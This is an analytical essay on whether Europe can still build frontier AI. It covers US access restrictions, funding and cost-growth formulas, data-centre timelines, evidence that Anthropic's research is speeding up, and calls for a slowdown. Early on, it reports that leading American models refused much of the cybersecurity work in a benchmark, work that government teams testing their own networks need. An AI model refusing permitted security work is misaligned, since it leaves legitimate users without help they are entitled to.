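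The suspension showed that Washington is able and willing to restrict a commercial AI model that allied countries use. It is weaker evidence that Washington would impose a general cut-off, because the restriction covered only two models from one company. Customers could presumably have switched to OpenAI or Google and lost at most a few months of progress. Mistral's best model at the time, Medium 3.5, was well over a year behind, so a European company that needed to replace Fable 5 quickly would have done better with a Chinese open-weight model.

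A European lab would still depend on Nvidia for new chips. But if the US government blocked deliveries, the lab would have years to adjust, while a customer of a closed model could lose access within a day.

Security agencies have another reason to want a model they control. American developers decide what their models will do, and their leading models refused much of the cybersecurity work in the CyberGym benchmark, on which Large 4 did well. A government team testing its own networks for weaknesses may get more use from a model that is nine months behind but will do the work than from a better one that refuses.

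## Whether there is a closing window

Since September 2024, researchers, officials and Mistral's chief executive have warned that a credible European effort to build frontier AI will soon stop being feasible. When that window closes depends on how far behind the leaders a lab is willing to be. With the money Mistral has now, it is already too late to match OpenAI and Anthropic, but there may be up to about two years left to beat the best open-weight models.

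### Who gave which deadline

The earliest of these warnings came from the Brussels think tank that later designed the "CERN for AI". The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) quotes its researcher Bálint Pataki as saying that such an institute "might be the last chance for the EU to catch up". In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki argued that the United States and China were investing so much that they would solidify their leads, and that catching up would cost more the longer Europe waited. They gave no date by which the window would close, but estimated that an institute would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on at most five campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

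The World Economic Forum's *The AI race is becoming a race to power* (May 2026) called Europe's window "limited" on the grounds that the countries that solve electricity supply first will define the next phase of AI. It gave no date for when the window would close, so nobody can check the claim.

The most detailed warning is *Europe 2031*, published by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues on 11 June 2026. It follows a fictional Commission official from January 2025 to March 2031. The public events up to June 2026 are real. Later events are speculative and involve invented companies, including Atlas, the leading American lab, and Helios, the leading European one. In the scenario, Europe's leaders respond to their dependence with slogans and rules about buying European, but they don't build enough data centres. By 2031, the US government can demand control of the Dutch company ASML in exchange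 for continued access to AI.

Europe 2031 (2026) is less definite about the scenario's deadline than press summaries, which have given it as summer 2026. In the August 2026 chapter, the leaders of Germany, France and the Commission conclude that if the ship is to be turned, "it must be turned now", and the official later remembers a couple of weeks that summer when the door felt open. But the epilogue places the lost opportunity in 2026 as a whole, and Europe 2031 adds in the accompanying notes that the exact dates are not the point.

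The deadline also concerns data centres more than language models. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) calls it unlikely that Europe can still meaningfully compete in large language models. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), co-author Daan Juijn recommends assuming by default that Europe has already lost that competition. Europe 2031 still considers it possible to bring tens of gigawatts of computing power onto European soil, partly with American companies, so that Europe has something to bargain with.

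In July 2026, the European Commission published the findings of its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which drew on more than 100 people. The forum cautioned that the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe to reach a position of strength, a period that would end between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It gave this warning because frontier AI was advancing very quickly and Europe still had too little computing infrastructure and growth capital for it. The forum wanted ambitious targets for 2030, but the Commission's summary doesn't include a result that would show whether Europe had used the time well. The findings are not the Commission's official position.

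Mistral's Arthur Mensch gave a slightly later deadline on 13 November, at the EU leaders' first summit on AI. He told them that decisions over the next two years would shape the industry for a decade, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

These warnings are less independent than they look. Max Reddel, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, and Juijn and Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote Europe 2031, all worked on the December 2025 report by Negele and colleagues. Pataki advised the Europe 2031 team. Mistral would gain from more public spending, as would the European AI developers and investors in the expert forum. The arguments may still be right, but the number of warnings adds little evidence for them.

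### How the predictions have fared

Only the 2024 warning is old enough to test properly, and its estimate of the chips needed was good. Each GB200 contains two graphics processors, so 200,000 of them would have equalled about a million H100s. At the end of 2025, Meta had about a million H100-equivalents and Anthropic had 1.2 million. The institute would therefore have started 2026 with about as much computing power as a leading lab, though by November a single American site had 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

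Europe built nothing on that scale, and the American lead grew, as Reddel and Pataki had predicted. Mistral's models were about four months behind at release in July 2024 and at least 15 months behind in April 2026. Catching up also became about five times as expensive, judging by what a leading lab spends on research computing.

The phrase "last chance" was still too strong. In October 2026, Mistral cut the lag to roughly eight to ten months with a small cluster and no such institute. The think tank published its fuller plan four months after the warning, so it didn't treat the chance as lost.

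One official plan has missed its launch date. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected France, Germany and the Commission to launch the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the first quarter of 2026. Juijn and colleagues write that the quarter ended without a launch, and in July the Commission was still promising updates.

Most of the dated events in Europe 2031 are still in the future, but several already have real counterparts. The first came two days after publication, when the US government demanded that Anthropic block foreigners from its newest model (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). Anthropic later restored access.

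| Event in Europe 2031 | Date in the scenario | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington limits Europe's access to frontier models | 2029 | Happened in June 2026, but only briefly |
| AI more than doubles the speed of American labs' research | November 2028 | Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast by October 2026 |
| A Chinese lab releases the weights of a model as capable as Claude Mythos | June 2027 | Likely by about the end of 2026, at the current lag in cybersecurity |
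| German and French leaders promise a European frontier model | September 2026 | Von der Leyen said that month that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology |
| The best European lab is still about 18 months behind | January 2028 | Mistral was roughly 8–10 months behind in October 2026 |

Events in the United States and China have come earlier than in the scenario, while Europe's best lab has done better than it does there. In the chapter on June 2026, a character says that Mistral will either sell itself or turn to consulting, and that either would end European frontier AI. In reality, Mistral raised €3 billion three months later and released Large 4 the month after that. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike shares the scenario's urgency but objects that it rests on a chain of uncertain assumptions, and the mixed record so far supports her objection.

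### When costs outgrow the money

The most direct way for a window to close is that the cost of entry grows faster than the money available to pay it. Suppose a lab has K times as much money a year as its goal costs now. Its money grows by a factor k each year and the cost by a factor g. After t years, the lab has K × (k/g)^t times what it needs. It falls short once that number drops below one, so

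time left = ln(K) / ln(g/k)

If a lab has three times the money it needs and its money grows 1.5-fold a year, how long it can keep up depends on how fast the cost grows. If the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have recently, the lab can afford it for 1.3 years. If the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, the lab can afford it for 2.15 years.

Faster budget growth helps more than a larger starting budget. In the first case, doubling the starting budget adds only ten months, while making the budget grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold adds two years. For a public institute with a fixed annual budget (k = 1), even a budget three times what is needed at the start is enough for less than eleven months.

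Dividing the money among several labs also gives each one less time to catch up. Germany wants to help create at least three European frontier labs by 2030, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Directorul general Mistral*. If three labs shared the budget in the example equally, each would start with exactly what it needed and fall short as soon as costs rose. Having three labs would make Europe less dependent on one company's decisions, but only if the total budget grew with the number of labs.

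Accepting a lag of L years postpones the date, because the follower's discount divides the cost by (g × e)^L, where e is the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year. Each year of lag therefore adds ln(g × e) / ln(g/k) years. The table shows the results for a lab that starts with three times the money needed to match the frontier, with k at 1.5 and e at 3.

| Accepted lag | Years left if costs grow 3.5-fold | Years left if costs grow 2.5-fold |
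|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Six months | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Nine months | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Twelve months | 4.1 | 6.1 |

No European lab has the $26 billion a year needed to stay level with the frontier. If Mistral spent its whole record round of about $3.5 billion on research computing in one year, K, the ratio of money available to money needed, would be 0.13. The logarithm of a number below one is negative, which means the window for staying level has already closed. Staying six months behind would cost $8–14 billion a year, which puts K between 0.25 and 0.44, so that window has closed too.

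Beating the best open-weight model costs perhaps $1–3.5 billion a year, which puts K between 1 and 3.5. Mistral would then have between zero and 1.5 years left. Its 2026 funding round was almost 1.8 times as large as its 2025 round, and if rounds keep growing at that rate, the upper limit rises to 1.8 years. That limit is generous because it assumes that Mistral raises a record round every year and spends none of the money on salaries or serving customers.

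The same formula gives the smallest lag Mistral could afford. With g at 3.5 and e at 3, $3.5 billion a year is enough to stay about ten months behind the frontier. Large 4's actual lag was close to that, though partly by luck, because Mistral trained it on chips funded by a much smaller round. If Mistral's funding grew 1.5-fold a year, the smallest lag it could afford would lengthen by about four months each year. On these assumptions, a European effort would fall steadily further behind until the result was no longer worth the money, but there is no particular day on which it would become impossible.

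The window would reopen if the leaders' costs grew more slowly than European funding, for example after a financial crash or once chip production limited their spending. If frontier costs grew only 1.1-fold a year, the shortest lag Mistral could afford would start at about 20 months, because the follower's discount is smaller when costs grow slowly, and then shrink by about three months a year. A much larger public commitment could also reopen the window, provided the budget kept growing. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* cites an estimate that sovereign AI would cost the EU €115 billion over ten years, six times the EU's own upper figure. A trade body with mostly American members commissioned the estimate, which covers more than a frontier lab. Even so, €115 billion spread evenly over ten years would keep a lab within six months of the frontier for only about five months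 before costs outgrew the budget.

### When building takes too long

A lab needs its chips before its money falls short, so it must decide to build well before the closing date, about two years before for a large site. In the example with costs growing 3.5-fold, a lab that wanted to match the frontier would have had to start eight months ago. It would have eight months left to decide if it accepted a six-month lag, and about one and a half to two years if it accepted a lag of nine to twelve months. The expert forum's deadline is therefore reasonable for a very well-funded lab that accepts a lag, but too late for one that wants to match the frontier.

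There is good evidence that European projects start slowly. Von der Leyen announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025, and the EU plans to choose the operators in early 2027, according to 이, in *라마 설계자들 파리에 모였다…AI 인프라 구축 나선 유럽*. Selection alone will have taken about two years. The EU still expects the first sites to operate in 2027, while Juijn and colleagues give 2029. The later date is more believable because building would take two years after the selection, unless the winners extend sites already under construction.

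Europe would fall further behind even if it met the official target. In June 2026, the Commission proposed a law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, or about 1.2-fold growth a year. If AI kept its present share of that capacity, more efficient chips would raise the growth of the EU's AI computing power to perhaps 1.6-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year.

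European governments have more control over how quickly data centres are built than over the cost of frontier models, because they issue the permits. Juijn and colleagues propose special zones where permits take three months instead of two years. They also want American cloud companies to do much of the building, since few European firms can do it at scale. Schaefer quotes Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe as objecting that this would give Europe "a false sense of security". Juijn replies that in the worst case a government could cut the power to an American-owned site on its territory. That threat might protect access to American models, but a European lab would still need a long lease or its own site to have chips to train on.

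Renting capacity shortens the wait. But Anthropic books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and doing the same would still use up most of the time in the example, unless a struggling American company gave up existing capacity.

### When the leaders keep the customers

A window could also close if the leading companies keep their customers and use the revenue to extend their lead. AI agents could make this more likely, because a business that builds its daily work around one company's agents has more to rebuild when it changes supplier than one that uses a chatbot. In the scenario Europe 2031, European firms have spent years building their work around agents by the time the United States rations access in 2029.

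So far, customers seem fairly free to switch suppliers. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and its chief executive says this halved its costs and improved overall performance. A market leader can also still be overtaken. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than five times that of Anthropic, the second-placed company, but by October 2026 Anthropic's was over 60% higher.

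Easy switching doesn't help a European lab much while its models are weaker. Customers of Mistral's rivals could switch to Mistral as easily as Ecosia could leave it for Chinese models, which were both cheaper and better. Customer loyalty is a smaller problem for Mistral than how its products compare with its rivals'. The exceptions are buyers with a reason to want a European supplier. Mensch says manufacturing is Mistral's largest market, and the company works with Airbus and ASML.

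Other customers could return quickly if they lost access to foreign models. In the scenario, demand for Helios's models soars as soon as Washington rations access, but the company has too few chips to meet it. If that is realistic, a European lab with spare capacity could win customers late, and a lack of capacity would do more to close the window than customers' habits.

Governments could keep part of the market open to European labs by buying from them, but strictly requiring public bodies to do so carries risks. Juijn and colleagues imagine a law that requires critical public services to use only European AI by 2032. The agencies that comply early have weaker cyberdefences and end up paying ransoms to hackers. A real public body that had to use a model nine months behind the frontier would face the same kind of risk.

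### When AI speeds up its own research

If better models help their developers build the next ones faster, the lab with the best model extends its lead. This is the most dangerous of the possible causes for a follower, because more money and faster permits might not make up for it.

The best evidence comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises their report of 5 November 2026. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in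 its own research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted key evidence because it was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than the measured doubling. They may be overestimating, or the pace may depend heavily on things their work can't speed up, such as chips for experiments.

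The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the labs. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Epoch AI's trend line for public reasoning models rose at a steady 14 ECI points a year until June 2026. The evidence for a doubling comes largely from three internal models that finished training between July and October.

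For a follower, the effect depends on its own pace. Each year, the lag grows by

1 − (follower's pace / frontier's pace)

years. If the whole frontier sped up as much as Anthropic has, it would gain about 27 ECI points a year. A follower that kept gaining 14 points a year, as Chinese labs have, would fall about six months further behind annually. One that gained 8.5, Mistral's pace between Large 2 and Medium 3.5, would lose eight months. Even a steady lag would mean more than it does now, because nine months would correspond to about 20 points instead of 10.

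Followers can use AI in their research too. Strong open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, and European engineers can buy access to American ones. Faster research also makes existing capabilities cheaper sooner, if the methods become public. But the leaders use better models than they sell, and have far more chips to run them on. Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests it also intends to keep the methods to itself. In Europe 2031, Helios gets almost no benefit from AI-assisted research by late 2028, because it has too little computing power and can't use the best American models internally. That is probably too pessimistic about access to good models, but Europe does have a shortage of chips.

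### How soon research could be automated

Forecasts of how soon AI could take over this research have changed quickly. In December 2025, Negele and colleagues considered 2030 to 2040 a plausible period for AI that matches people at most useful mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on earlier milestones, such as the point at which a leading lab would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group made only a slight further change in mid-2026.

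Its November update was much more drastic. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless labs or governments substantially slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

Others take the possibility seriously but are less sure of the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

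Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is progressing more slowly than benchmark trends imply. Data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI shows that the tasks models complete reliably are much shorter than those trends imply. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real research is messier. METR's doubling is also based on well-specified tests, so the two findings can both be true. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

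If the AI Futures Project is right, no European frontier project that starts now can finish in time. A gigafactory opening in 2029 would come two years after the leading labs had automated their research, and access to other people's models would matter more than building one. If Naam is right, the deadline depends on money and construction time, and a European effort could still achieve something over the next few years. A sensible plan would have to be useful in both cases. Chips in Europe meet that test better than a single training run, because they can also run whatever models Europe can obtain.

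This window could reopen if the leaders slowed down, if someone published the methods, or if automated research met a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, although Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

### Whether a slowdown would help a follower

American labs have begun to talk about slowing down. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to pace development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace development at some point. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

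The delays announced so far are too short to matter to Mistral. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In six weeks, the frontier advances 1.6 ECI points at the established pace and about 3 at the doubled one. Large 4 is perhaps 17 points behind the best model of early December, so even if every leading lab had stopped completely for those six weeks, less than a fifth of the gap would have closed. Only one lab delayed one stage of training, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

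A pause at the frontier would have to last more than a year for a European lab to catch up. Closing a 17-point gap would take about 15 months at the Chinese labs' pace and two years at Mistral's earlier pace. It would probably take longer in practice, because a lab has less to copy as it approaches a frontier that has stopped moving.

Mistral didn't join the calls for a slowdown, which it regards as an American tactic to consolidate the lead, according to Boursorama. That suspicion makes little sense for a voluntary pause by the leaders, which would give everyone else time to catch up. It is more reasonable for regulation, because compulsory tests and security measures would take up a larger share of a small company's budget. A limit on training compute could also preserve the leaders' advantage if it applied to followers before they had caught up.

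A pause in releases could harm European companies that are trying to catch up. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If a lab withholds its models but keeps using them for research, European companies appear to catch up on public rankings while the real gap grows. They also cannot use the new models in their own work.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. That delay is long enough to change the outcome, because it would leave time to build several generations of European data centres. But the plan would need US government support, and President Trump rejected even Amodei's voluntary slowdown.
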